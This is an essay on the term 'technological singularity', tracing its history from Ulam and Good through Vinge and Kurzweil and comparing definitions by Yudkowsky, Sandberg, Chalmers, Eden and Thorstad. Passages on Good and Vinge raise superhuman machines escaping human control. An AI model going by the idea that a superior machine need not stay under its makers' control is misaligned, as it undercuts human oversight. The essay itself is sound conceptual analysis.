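# The meaning and usefulness of the term "technological singularity"

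## What does the term name, and where does it come from?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point or period at which technical change becomes so fast, or so strange, that human affairs cannot go on as before. In most accounts, the cause is machines more intelligent than people. Mathematicians and physicists had used the word "singularity" for generations before anyone applied it to technology. The American mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave it its present sense in the 1980s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a much larger audience with a 2005 book. Since 2025, some heads of AI companies have said that the singularity has begun.

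People ask whether a technological singularity will happen much more often than they ask whether the term expresses anything that older words could not. Robin Hamilton (2010) asked whether it added anything to "homeostasis, event horizon, discontinuity, tipping point, change of state, etc." in a message headed *Singularity*, sent on 19 February 2010 to the mailing list of the American Dialect Society, a scholarly society that studies English in North America.

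That was the last of several questions in Hamilton's message. Hamilton also asked whether Vinge's sense had settled enough to enter dictionaries, and whether anyone had stretched it further. Hamilton suggested that Google and Wikipedia might count as "mini-singularity events" because each had suddenly changed state as it grew. Another question was whether the word had something to do with how feedback loops have good effects in computing and bad effects elsewhere. Hamilton contrasted banks, which grow too big to fail, with Wikipedia, which finally succeeds because of its size.

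Some twelve hours later, Hamilton explained that the occasion was a quarrel among members of several poetry mailing lists about where to publish, print versus online magazines, the standing of creative-writing degrees and the power of blogs. Hamilton wondered whether Vinge's idea could apply to what the Web was doing to poetry, and worded the question in two ways. One asked about the usefulness of "singularity" as a "hermeneutic metaphor" (a comparison that helps to interpret something) for the dispersed state of British and American verse. The other was "How do you sell a poetry pamphlet today?"

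The thread ran to nine messages, according to the list's index, *February 2010 Archives by date*, and most of the replies were about dictionaries. Joel Berson asked which sense Hamilton meant, since "singularity" was already in dictionaries. Eric Nielsen and Mark Mandel worked out which of Wikipedia's several articles Hamilton had been reading. The best-informed answer came from Jeff Prucher, editor of *Brave New Words*, Oxford's dictionary of science fiction. He said that, as far as he knew, only his own book and Wiktionary had Vinge's sense, and the *Oxford English Dictionary* did not. He had not seen the sense extended further, but he had not been looking.

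Victor Steinbok was hostile to the term. He pointed out that the word "singularity" went back to the fourteenth century and that its mathematical use was centuries old, so Vinge could hardly have coined it. He suspected that the idea rested on a misunderstanding of "exponential" in Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. When Hamilton replied that Vinge taught mathematics for a living, Steinbok apologised for disparaging his training, but objected more precisely that the technological singularity joins the word's traditional meaning to "inventive, but, ultimately, unsupported theory". He added that science-fiction writers had coined thousands of words, most of them rightly forgotten, and that dictionaries had no obligation to include this one.

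That is an objection to the theory more than to the word. Eighteenth-century chemists had a useful word in "phlogiston", the substance that burning bodies were supposed to release. They could say what would count as phlogiston, which is partly how they found out that there was none. Whether a word is clear and useful is therefore a separate question from whether the thing it names exists. None of Berson, Nielsen, Prucher and Steinbok compared "singularity" with any item on Hamilton's list, so the question remained much as Hamilton had left it.

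### The older words, and two kinds of feedback

The five expressions on the list come from different fields. *Homeostasis*, a term from physiology, means keeping a system's internal conditions within narrow limits, as a healthy body holds its temperature near 37 °C. A *tipping point* is a threshold past which a change sustains itself and carries the system to a different state. A *change of state*, or phase transition, is a shift of a whole system from one form of organisation to another, as when water freezes. A *discontinuity* in mathematics is a break in a curve, while in the study of technology it is a single step of progress well above the earlier trend. An *event horizon* is the boundary around a black hole from within which no signal can escape.

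Homeostasis is a system's tendency to stay as it is. It is relevant here because systems maintain it through feedback.

A feedback loop exists wherever the result of a process affects the process itself. Negative feedback counteracts any departure from a set level. For example, a thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on when the room cools below that temperature and off when the room has warmed up again. Positive feedback reinforces the change that started it. If a microphone is close to its own loudspeaker, it picks up a faint hum, the loudspeaker plays the hum louder, and the microphone picks it up again, until within a second or so the hum has become a howl. The howl stops growing when the amplifier reaches its maximum output, and some similar limit applies to every positive feedback that anyone has observed.

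"Positive" and "negative" describe the kind of feedback, not whether its effects are welcome, though Hamilton's message conflated the two meanings. Wikipedia's growth (more articles bring more readers, some of whom write more articles) and a bank run (withdrawals frighten other depositors into withdrawing too) are both positive feedback, but only Wikipedia's growth is welcome. Homeostasis depends on negative feedback, while most stories about a technological singularity depend on positive feedback, with better machines helping to make better machines. However, the word "singularity" entered the subject before the idea of this feedback loop did.

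### Von Neumann's remark and Good's explosion

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) wrote *John von Neumann*, a memoir of his friend, a fellow mathematician who had worked on early electronic computers and died the year before. In it, Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. These made it seem, he wrote, that people were nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", and that life in its familiar form could not go on after it.

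Ulam's report of the conversation is a single sentence, between von Neumann's worry about the future standing of science and some stories about his sense of humour. Ulam gives no date for the conversation and uses no quotation marks, though he uses them for von Neumann's words in the sentence just before. The phrase may therefore be von Neumann's or Ulam's. An archive file, Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958), *Ulam Obituary*, shows that the phrase was already in the draft Ulam sent to Robert Oppenheimer, director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, at the end of December 1957, so it was not a late addition by an editor. Oppenheimer answered that he would not change a word.

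On this account, the acceleration of technology in general was expected to change the whole conduct of human life. The remark does not mention thinking machines or machines that improve themselves. A few pages later, Ulam discusses von Neumann's work on computing machines and the theory of automata, but he does not connect it to the remark.

The comparison was almost certainly with mathematics, where an "essential singularity" is one kind of point at which a function breaks down. On the next page Ulam uses another term from the same branch of mathematics, when he says that von Neumann's vast knowledge of history shaped his view of the future by "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation is a method of extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined, and it cannot extend a function through a singularity. Ulam does not connect the two remarks, but a mathematical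 reader of the *Bulletin* might well have concluded that von Neumann forecast by extending the past and that the singularity was a point beyond which this method would fail.

The idea of the self-improving machine came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good gave talks on the subject in October 1962 and January 1963 and finished a first draft that April, according to his own note, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than any that people design, including itself. Those machines could do the same again, and the resulting "intelligence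 explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded from this that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. He was in favour of this, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early. Most of the paper is about how a brain might store and recall meaning, because Good believed that a designer would need to understand human thought better before building the machine.

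Good's passage naming the intelligence explosion does not contain the word "singularity", and its image is different in kind from Ulam's. An explosion is a physical reaction that feeds itself, and its mechanism is known. People can describe and measure it from outside and survey what is left afterwards. Good says that positive feedback in the design of machines would change the rank of human intelligence. He does not say that the result would be unimaginable, and he describes the machine as still talking with its makers and giving them advice.

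### Vinge's singularity

Vinge connected the word "singularity" with intelligent machines. In a 2001 interview, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. It then struck him that once there was an intelligence equal to the human one, the creative impetus would soon no longer come from people, and what followed would be "in some sense unknowable". In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls his column in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, an American magazine of science and science fiction, his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The dictionary's editors have found no earlier example of this sense and are still asking readers for one.

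In the column, Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then have reached "a kind of singularity". He compared it to a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He thus took the comparison from physics rather than mathematics, and narrowed the cause from technology in general to minds greater than human ones. In this first version, the main change is that the world passes beyond human understanding. Vinge makes no claim in the passage about speed, and does not describe a loop of machines designing machines.

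Vinge came to the idea partly through writing fiction. In the same column, he complained that a writer who wanted to set a realistic story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back, or the world of the story would be unintelligible. He based the plot of his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) on this problem. In it, a few survivors live on an Earth from which everyone else has disappeared, and they do not know why. Before the disappearance, one group of slightly enhanced people had learned to distil antimatter from the sun, but another group, from only two years later, finds such projects boring.

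In a short afterword, Vinge said a singularity was very unlikely to be a clean vanishing of the human race, as it is in the novel. He added that such a vanishing would be the counterpart in time of the silence astronomers meet when they listen for other civilisations. Like the column, the afterword takes its comparison from physics and astronomy, and the cause is again greater-than-human intelligence. What happens to ordinary people is now left open.

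The term spread through Vinge's 1993 lecture *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which he gave that March at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored. He made his claim more boldly than before, predicting that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

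For Vinge, the cause of the singularity was superhuman intelligence from any source, and he listed four possibilities. Computers might "wake up", large networks might do so together with their users, links between person and computer might become so close that the user counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He guessed that the routes starting from humans would be easier than AI alone. Many later definitions, including the dictionary's, emphasize artificial intelligence and so leave out cases that Vinge deliberately included.

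He explains why the change would be so large by comparing it with evolution. Animals adapt, but mostly no faster than natural selection works, because each variation has to be tested in the real world. People can test ideas in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that could do this faster still would be roughly as far beyond present-day people as they are beyond animals. Progress would speed up, and because it would include making still more intelligent minds, each generation of minds would arrive sooner than the last.

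This is Good's loop, and Vinge quotes Good's passage in full. He thought Good had grasped the runaway but missed its most disturbing consequence, that the machine would no more remain our tool than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He also called the process "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", and Steinbok's complaint has some basis here, because exponential growth has a constant doubling time, is finite at every date, and has no special moment at which it becomes a runaway. Yet the process Vinge describes, in which the intervals themselves get shorter, would be faster than exponential if each step brought a comparable gain, so only his use of the word "exponential" was imprecise.

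Vinge's lecture replaces the black hole with three other comparisons. It likens the singularity to the rise of humankind, to an "opaque wall across the future" that science-fiction writers had begun to feel, and to the shock wave that moves closer to a body in a gas as the body passes a critical speed. None of these comparisons is a calculation, and Vinge did not present them as calculations.

The lecture also contains the first careful distinction between two uses of the word. Vinge quotes Ulam's sentence and remarks that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity", though Ulam was paraphrasing, so his sentence can't prove that von Neumann used the word. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas in his own use "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he argues, there would be only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed.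 In that future, engineers fail to automate the design of their own machines, computers level off in the early 2000s at a very high performance, and no machine becomes conscious. The result looks like a golden age, but it is also the end of progress. Vinge took this picture from the molecular biologist Gunther Stent, and he was clear that it was not a singularity, however rich or strange life in it might become.

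In *What is the singularity?*, Damien Broderick (2001) quotes Vinge's later explanation that by "singularity" he meant "a place where a model of physical reality fails". Vinge also liked that, in general relativity, things in or near many singularities are unknowable. He added that he did not necessarily see any "vertical asymptotes", the places where the line on a graph rises without limit. He also told a group of critics, whose comments the economist Robin Hanson had collected, that his version did not imply that anything became infinite.

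Vinge's statements differ on how complete the failure would be. In a remark reproduced by Elon University, he describes things as "completely unknowable beyond that point". In the reply to the critics, he says only that progress would become qualitatively less understandable than past advances. This weaker claim is much easier to defend, but the stronger one is what fits the comparison to a black hole.

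### Kurzweil, and quarrels about who was first

Other writers did not keep to Vinge's distinction. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes a 1989 passage in which the novelist Marc Stiegler explained singularity as a time when technology changes so quickly that the effort to keep up overwhelms people. This is close to von Neumann's sense, though Stiegler credited it to Vinge. By 1994, within a dozen years of the panel on which Vinge first used the word, a writer in the magazine *Science Fiction Eye* was making fun of people who talked excitedly about the Singularity and dismissed microelectronics as a doomed industry.

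Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) introduced most people outside science fiction to the term. Kurzweil describes the singularity as a future period, not an instant, in which technology changes so quickly and deeply that it irreversibly transforms human life. He predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. He attributes this change to a long trend of exponential improvement in information technology, in which each generation of tools helps to build the next. He expects the trend to continue after machines match human intelligence and to lead to a merger of people and machines. Superhuman intelligence is part of his account, but as a continuation of a trend he traces back through the whole history of technology and, before that, of life.

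Kurzweil introduces the word with the mathematical example of dividing a constant by a number that approaches zero, then with the physical example of a collapsed star, though he grants that the growth he forecasts would stay finite. He also wrote a long book predicting, with dates, what would happen during and after the singularity. Vinge had chosen the word because it marked the point where such forecasts fail. This conflict is the clearest sign that by 2005 two people could use the term seriously and mean nearly incompatible things. In 2011 a writer in *The New Yorker* treated "the Singularity" as Kurzweil's word and defined it simply as the moment when artificial intelligence becomes as strong as humankind or stronger.

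The idea may be older than the term. Mahendra Prasad has argued in *AI Magazine* that the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, first proposed and modelled an intelligence explosion. John W. Campbell's story "The Last Evolution" (1932) describes machines that surpass people. Much of the dispute over origins disappears once the idea and the terms are credited separately. Condorcet and Campbell are possible sources of the idea, Good of the phrase "intelligence explosion", Ulam or von Neumann of the word "singularity" applied to human history, and Vinge of "technological singularity" with superhuman minds as its cause. Hamilton's summary, "Coined by Vernor Vinge", is correct for Vinge's use of "technological singularity" but not for the earlier use of "singularity".

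### A test for the word

This history doesn't settle whether the term is useful, since neither a long history nor a disputed one can show that. A workable standard for answering Hamilton's question is that a word adds something if it distinguishes two cases that older words would describe the same way.

Vinge's lecture suggests two futures to compare. In one, computers become immensely powerful and produce great wealth, and daily life becomes unrecognisable within a generation, but no mind is greater than human. In the other, the outward change is just as large and fast, but minds greater than human direct it. An observer might say of either future that society had passed a tipping point, that its state had changed, or that progress had jumped above its old trend. Vinge would call only the second a singularity. The term is useful, at least in his sense, if those older terms fit both futures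 equally well, but not if one of them, examined closely, already picks out the second.

The test deliberately does not require either case to ever happen, just as phlogiston could be well defined without existing. It also disregards how thrilling or frightening a word is, because those qualities may explain the word's success but do not make it informative. The test must be applied to each sense separately, since a distinction that Vinge drew does not help a speaker who means what Stiegler meant.

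A use of the term can also fail this test outright. Hamilton suggested that Google and Wikipedia had been through "mini-singularity events", then defined such an event in the same message as a "state-change", one of the older terms on Hamilton's own list.

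## How many different things does the term mean?

Vinge and Stiegler used the word in two senses within a decade, and more have appeared since. Danaylov (2012) collected seventeen in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, while other writers have counted nine, three and one. The totals differ partly because some writers count wordings, some count theories, and some look for what all the theories have in common. Two people are using different senses if they could agree on every fact about what happened and still disagree about whether it was a singularity.

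### Three schools

Eliezer Yudkowsky's short essay *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007) sorts believers in a singularity into three schools and gives each a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim. This is the division that later writers return to. Yudkowsky wrote the essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

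The core claim of the *accelerating change* school, to which he assigns Kurzweil, is that technology feeds on itself, so change keeps getting faster while people expect about as much of it as they have seen in their own lives. The school's strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when a technology such as AI will arrive.

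Yudkowsky associates the *event horizon* school with Vinge. Its core claim is that technology will soon improve on human brains, which have produced all progress so far, and that the resulting future will be different in kind and stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable, because knowing what a superhuman mind would do requires being at least as intelligent as it is. Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict its moves could play chess as well as it did.

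The *intelligence explosion* school consists of Good and Yudkowsky. Its core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that minds far beyond the human level appear before the process reaches any physical limit.

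The three core claims fit together well. Technology speeds up and eventually improves minds, which then speed it up further and make the world strange. But Yudkowsky argues that the strong claims tend to contradict each other. For example, someone might extend Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what the world will be like in 2099. An adherent of the event horizon school must object that the forecaster is trying to outguess minds better than his own. An adherent of the intelligence explosion school must object that the curve is wrong, because it is based on the progress of human engineers, and by then the engineers would be machines working at the speed of transistors.

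The other two schools conflict, although Yudkowsky does not spell this out. The claim that machines will improve themselves until they reach physical limits is a prediction about what superhuman minds will do, and nobody can make such predictions if the future of those minds is absolutely unpredictable.

The extent of the first conflict depends on the forecast. A physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without following any molecule, and a forecaster might likewise predict the price of computing in 2099 without knowing what anyone will compute. The strong event-horizon claim rules out such a forecast only if the price depends on choices that superhuman minds make, as it surely would if they were designing the chips. The contradiction therefore holds for the forecasts people most want, but perhaps not for all forecasts.

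Yudkowsky complained that people mash the schools together into "Singularity paste". Someone who takes the date from Kurzweil, the speed from Good and the unpredictability from Vinge is making three claims that cannot all be true in their strong forms. Using one word for all three makes the conflict hard to see.

Yudkowsky also rejected some definitions, including one from an old FAQ by the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. It defined the singularity as the inflection point, when technology develops fastest, just before it begins to slow. He objected that this is only a definition, with no argument behind it. That standard is reasonable for a school of thought but too strict for a sense of a word. "Inflection point" picks out a definite moment and distinguishes it from others, and a sense of a word doesn't need to do more.

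### Nine meanings

Sandberg (2010), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, kept the inflection point and much else. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, listed nine meanings that he had found in the literature:

- accelerating change, meaning exponential or faster growth in technology, with economic and social change to match;
- self-improving technology, where better tools shorten the time it takes to develop the next ones;
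- an intelligence explosion, Good's loop;
- the emergence of superintelligence, however it comes about;
- a prediction horizon, past which present knowledge does not allow forecasts;
- a phase transition to a new form of organisation, for instance when posthuman or artificial minds succeed humanity;
- a complexity disaster, in which a more and more interconnected society pays better and better but grows unstable, until a crisis ends the pattern;
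- an inflexion point, where acceleration gives way to slowing;
- infinite progress, a rate of advance that becomes infinite at a finite date, which Sandberg says few people, if any, think plausible.

Sandberg adds that the three main groupings are accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and the intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. These match Yudkowsky's schools, but the agreement is not independent, because Sandberg cites Yudkowsky and traces the grouping to a 1998 comment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Sandberg does not assign each author to one meaning, and he notes that even Vinge's 1993 lecture uses several. The lecture does contain Good's loop, the superhuman minds and the opaque wall.

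Several of the nine meanings differ under the check proposed above. The inflexion point is where growth stops accelerating, so two people could agree on the whole curve of technical growth and still place the singularity at different points on it. Sandberg mentions an estimate by D. J. LePoire that puts the midpoint of progress in physics at about 1925, so in this sense physics had its singularity a century ago. He also describes the economist Robin Hanson's reconstruction of world output as three eras of steady growth, with doubling times of roughly 224,000 years for hunting, 909 for farming and 6.3 for industry. If each change of era was a phase transition, there have already been several singularities, whereas Kurzweil and Vinge each expected one, in the future.

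The meanings also require different evidence. Long records of population, output or patents could show whether change has been accelerating. Sandberg says that such records probably cannot support or refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon, because neither has to arise from an existing trend. He found many mathematical models of growth but hardly any of how an intelligence explosion might happen. Evidence of accelerating change is therefore not evidence of an intelligence explosion, although the shared name makes it easy to think so.

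Sandberg's most useful case is what he calls "linear takeover". In it, machines gain one point a year on a scale where nearly all people score between 95 and 100. The machines seem stupid for most of a century, then pass everybody in about five years. This steady progress looks like a leap because people notice small differences near their own level and miss larger ones below it. Sandberg classes the case as both an emergence of superintelligence and a phase transition, even though it involves no acceleration or feedback loop.

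### Chalmers chooses one sense

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes three senses of the term. In the loose sense, ever faster technical change has unpredictable consequences. In the very strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers consistently uses the sense between these, which he considers the core one. It refers to an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

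He then defines his terms. *AI* is artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's, *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and *AI++*, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

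Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++ before too long. Every step of his argument carries the condition "absent defeaters", where defeaters are disasters, a lack of will, or deliberate prevention. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades.

The third premise describes the explosion. The first machine to surpass all humans is more intelligent than its maker by some margin, which we can call one step. Chalmers assumes that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, which he calls the proportionality thesis. If so, the machine can build a successor at least one step above itself, the successor can do the same, and enough steps add up to superintelligence. He grants that the result depends on how one measures intelligence. If the argument works on one scale, there is almost certainly another,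 perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails, so the scale has to match what people ordinarily mean by "intelligence".

This definition leaves out unpredictability, which Vinge treated as central. Chalmers goes on to discuss how people might steer a singularity towards a good outcome and whether a person could survive being copied into a computer. Neither discussion would make sense if nothing could be known about what follows a singularity. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to twenty-six commentaries, he uses the two terms interchangeably, writing of "a singularity (or an intelligence explosion)". This usage is clear, but if the two terms are synonyms, "singularity" adds nothing to Good's 1965 phrase.

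### Three shared features

Amnon Eden, a computer scientist, came to nearly the opposite conclusion from Sandberg's. He had co-edited *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), a volume of essays by supporters and critics. In *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), he concedes that the contributors to the earlier volume disagree about causes, consequences, timing and even whether a singularity is an event or a period. Yet he finds that all careful accounts of a singularity in this half-century have acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence in common.

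That claim is hard to test, because any account that doesn't fit the formula can be dismissed as not "careful". Sandberg's list includes linear takeover, which involves no acceleration, and an inflexion point, which doesn't require superintelligence, so either some of the listed accounts are careless or the formula has exceptions. Chaisson, a contributor to Eden's volume, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but denies the discontinuity. Eden's formula has also changed, since the definition in the 2012 volume left out superintelligence, which he says the editors thought was implied.

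The shared features are also very broad. Eden counts growth in intelligence, computing power per dollar, economic output and the density of energy flow as acceleration. A discontinuity may last a few hours or several decades, and he explains it both as a turning point in history and as a limit on what anyone can foresee, which are separate entries on Sandberg's list. One writer might expect a single program to surpass its makers overnight, and another might expect medicine and computing to merge with human bodies over fifty years. Both accounts have all three features, but hardly any observation would confirm both.

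Three features that always occur together can still form one concept if something explains why they do. Physicians group fever, rash and cough under the name measles because one virus causes all three. Good's loop could be the common cause here, because superhuman minds would speed up the design of better minds, and that speed would cause a break in history. But then the loop defines the concept, and the term has Chalmers's core sense. Without the loop, Eden's formula describes a family of forecasts, and people can believe any two of its parts while doubting the third.

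The formula is still useful for ruling things out. It excludes Hamilton's "mini-singularity events" at Google and Wikipedia, and the golden age that Vinge contrasted with his singularity, solely because they lack superintelligence.

Although Eden finds one formula for the singularity, he still calls the term ambiguous. He says it refers either to machine superintelligence, usually imagined as a threat to human existence, or to the superintelligence of enhanced humans, usually imagined as a triumph over disease and ageing. Whether the event turns out well is not part of the term's meaning, just as "war" means the same thing whether it ends in victory or defeat. Who becomes superintelligent is a real difference, but writers draw the line between machines and humans in different places. Chalmers stipulates that people with computing implants count as artificial. If such people became more intelligent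 than everyone else, Chalmers would call it the arrival of AI+, Eden would call it a posthuman singularity, and Vinge would simply have called it the singularity, since he allowed for both machines and enhanced humans as routes to it.

### Four terms that come apart

People often use "singularity" interchangeably with "intelligence explosion", "recursive self-improvement" and "hard takeoff". The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) credits von Neumann with calling the intelligence explosion a singularity, though he died eight years before Good published the phrase "intelligence explosion". *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the singularity as the end state, the intelligence explosion as the process that leads to it, and recursive self-improvement as the mechanism that drives the process. These distinctions are helpful as long as readers don't assume that recursive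 self-improvement must cause an intelligence explosion, or that an intelligence explosion must lead to a singularity.

Recursive self-improvement can happen without an explosion. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, imagines a system in which each gain is half the one before. If it starts at 100, it might gain 50, then 25, then 12.5, but it would never pass 200. Chalmers considers a similar sequence as a possible objection, with gains of 10 per cent, 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on, which would leave the final system only about 21 per cent above the first. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, deliberately defines recursive self-improvement broadly enough to include gains that soon fizzle out, and even cases where humans still do almost all the work.

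A hard takeoff can happen without recursive self-improvement. AISafety.info, a website that introduces AI safety, makes this point when comparing the terms. It reports that Yudkowsky now thinks ordinary improvement by human researchers may produce large enough leaps before recursive self-improvement does. If a company's engineers found a new training method, applied it once, and within a week had a system far more capable than any person, that would be a hard takeoff in which no machine had improved a machine.

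According to AISafety.info, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers an intelligence explosion very likely but predicts a slow takeoff. He expects AI self-improvement to start slowly and continue for some time before it becomes very fast.

Speed or labour can also explode without any increase in intelligence. Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which machines of human ability design faster processors, run on them, and so design the next ones sooner. The machines would think faster and faster, but no better. Ord makes a related point about recent economic models of AI research, many of which measure how much work a given amount of computing can do. He calls what these models describe an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion, because the number of artificial researchers grows rapidly but the models do not represent any of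 them becoming more intelligent.

Whether an intelligence explosion can happen without a singularity depends on what "singularity" means. It cannot in Chalmers's sense, because he treats the two as the same thing. It could if the word means a prediction horizon, because if Good's docile machine explained its plans, its makers could follow events that they could not have brought about. In the strict mathematical sense, which Ord uses and which *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) applies to the capability of AI systems, even an enormous explosion is not a singularity if the growing quantity stays finite. An explosion also might not be a singularity if the word means a transformed society. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that models may improve quickly while the economy remains tied to human timescales, because factories, deliveries and institutions still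 have to change.

### What does Thorstad refute?

The choice of definition has the clearest consequences in the dispute over *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), by the philosopher David Thorstad. He uses a scheme from Eden's 2012 volume, in which a singularity hypothesis has three parts: a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that this will lead to a discontinuity in human history. In his version, the quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents. Its growth is exponential or hyperbolic (faster than exponential) and continues through many orders of magnitude. The discontinuity comes when agents orders of magnitude more intelligent than people control human destiny. In a footnote, he sets aside weaker economic claims, which he calls contentious but worth serious consideration.

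Thorstad gives five reasons for doubting that such growth would last:

- Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014 only because industry poured in labour and capital while the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold.
- A single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work but not the rest, the whole becomes at most ten times faster.
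- Energy, money and the size of atoms all set limits.
- Exponential increases in computing have brought roughly linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reserves.

The last reason faces the problem of scales that Chalmers raised. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic. In chess, a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one, and an 800-point lead means about a hundred to one. A steady gain in points is therefore an exponential gain in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad reasonably asks believers to say which notion of intelligence they mean, but the evidence of slow growth needs the same clarification.

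The other four reasons apply mainly to growth that continues very far. Thorstad himself says that falling research productivity may not greatly threaten progress "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. His argument barely affects linear takeover, which requires no acceleration.

Even Chalmers's singularity is less demanding than the one Thorstad describes. Thorstad notes that intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and he gives this as an example of exponential growth too slow for an explosion. Chalmers allows "decades" for the step from AI+ to AI++, and suggests that a hundredfold advantage over humans might count as superintelligence. At the same doubling rate, that would take about thirteen years, so the growth Thorstad considers too slow would be fast enough for Chalmers's definition.

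Chalmers and Thorstad also disagree about substance. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person, arguing that a small difference in ability separated someone who could design a computer from someone who could not. Thorstad answers that one example from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained, cannot show that the thesis would hold through many rounds of improvement. He adds that Turing's gift was for design, and that more intelligent people might have lacked it. This objection is strong on either definition, because Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for enough steps to reach AI++, even if each step takes years.

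*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to the philosophers' criticism, grants that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but defends the claim that recursive self-improvement could, within a short time, change the abilities of AI models enough to matter for safety. Thorstad could accept that claim without giving up his own, since a change can matter for safety long before anything is a thousand times more intelligent than a person. Both sides can therefore be right under their own definitions. Thorstad writes that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". That is reasonable if the hypothesis means decades of runaway growth, but a reader who takes "singularity" in the weaker sense will think he has dismissed much more.

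The table below gives an observation for each of Sandberg's nine senses. The last column shows whether what each sense describes could happen in a world where no mind ever surpasses the human mind, which is the test from Vinge's two futures.

| Sense | What would show that it had occurred | Possible without superhuman minds? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Comparable technical advances arrive at shorter and shorter intervals across many fields | Yes |
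| Self-improving technology | Each generation of tools measurably cuts the time needed to develop the next | Yes |
| Intelligence explosion | AI systems design better successors, over many generations, until one far exceeds the best human minds | No |
| Emergence of superintelligence | A mind of any origin far outperforms the best people in nearly every field | No |
| Prediction horizon | Forecasting methods that used to beat guesswork stop doing so on most questions about human affairs | Yes, if change is fast enough |
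| Phase transition | A new kind of organisation takes over the work of running society | Yes |
| Complexity disaster | A crisis ends the old pattern of growth, and no innovation of the earlier kind restores it | Yes |
| Inflexion point | Technical progress peaks in speed and then slows for good, which is visible only afterwards | Yes |
| Infinite progress | Nothing could, because every measurement is finite | Yes, on paper |

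## Does anything have to become infinite?

Infinite progress, the last entry in the table, is the closest to the mathematical meaning of "singularity", but hardly anyone expects it to happen. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no value or around which it stops behaving regularly. The most familiar kind is growth without limit, but there are others, and one of them may have suggested the word to von Neumann or Ulam.

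### Poles and essential singularities

The function 1/(1−t) equals 1 when t is 0, 10 when t is 0.9, 100 when t is 0.99 and 1,000 when t is 0.999. At t = 1 the formula divides by zero, so the function has no value there. This type of singularity is called a *pole*. It is fairly mild, because multiplying the function by (1−t) removes it, and a stronger pole can be removed with a higher power of (1−t). The function has values again after t = 1, such as −1 at t = 2, but the number of people or computers can't be negative, so the formula can only describe either one before t = 1.

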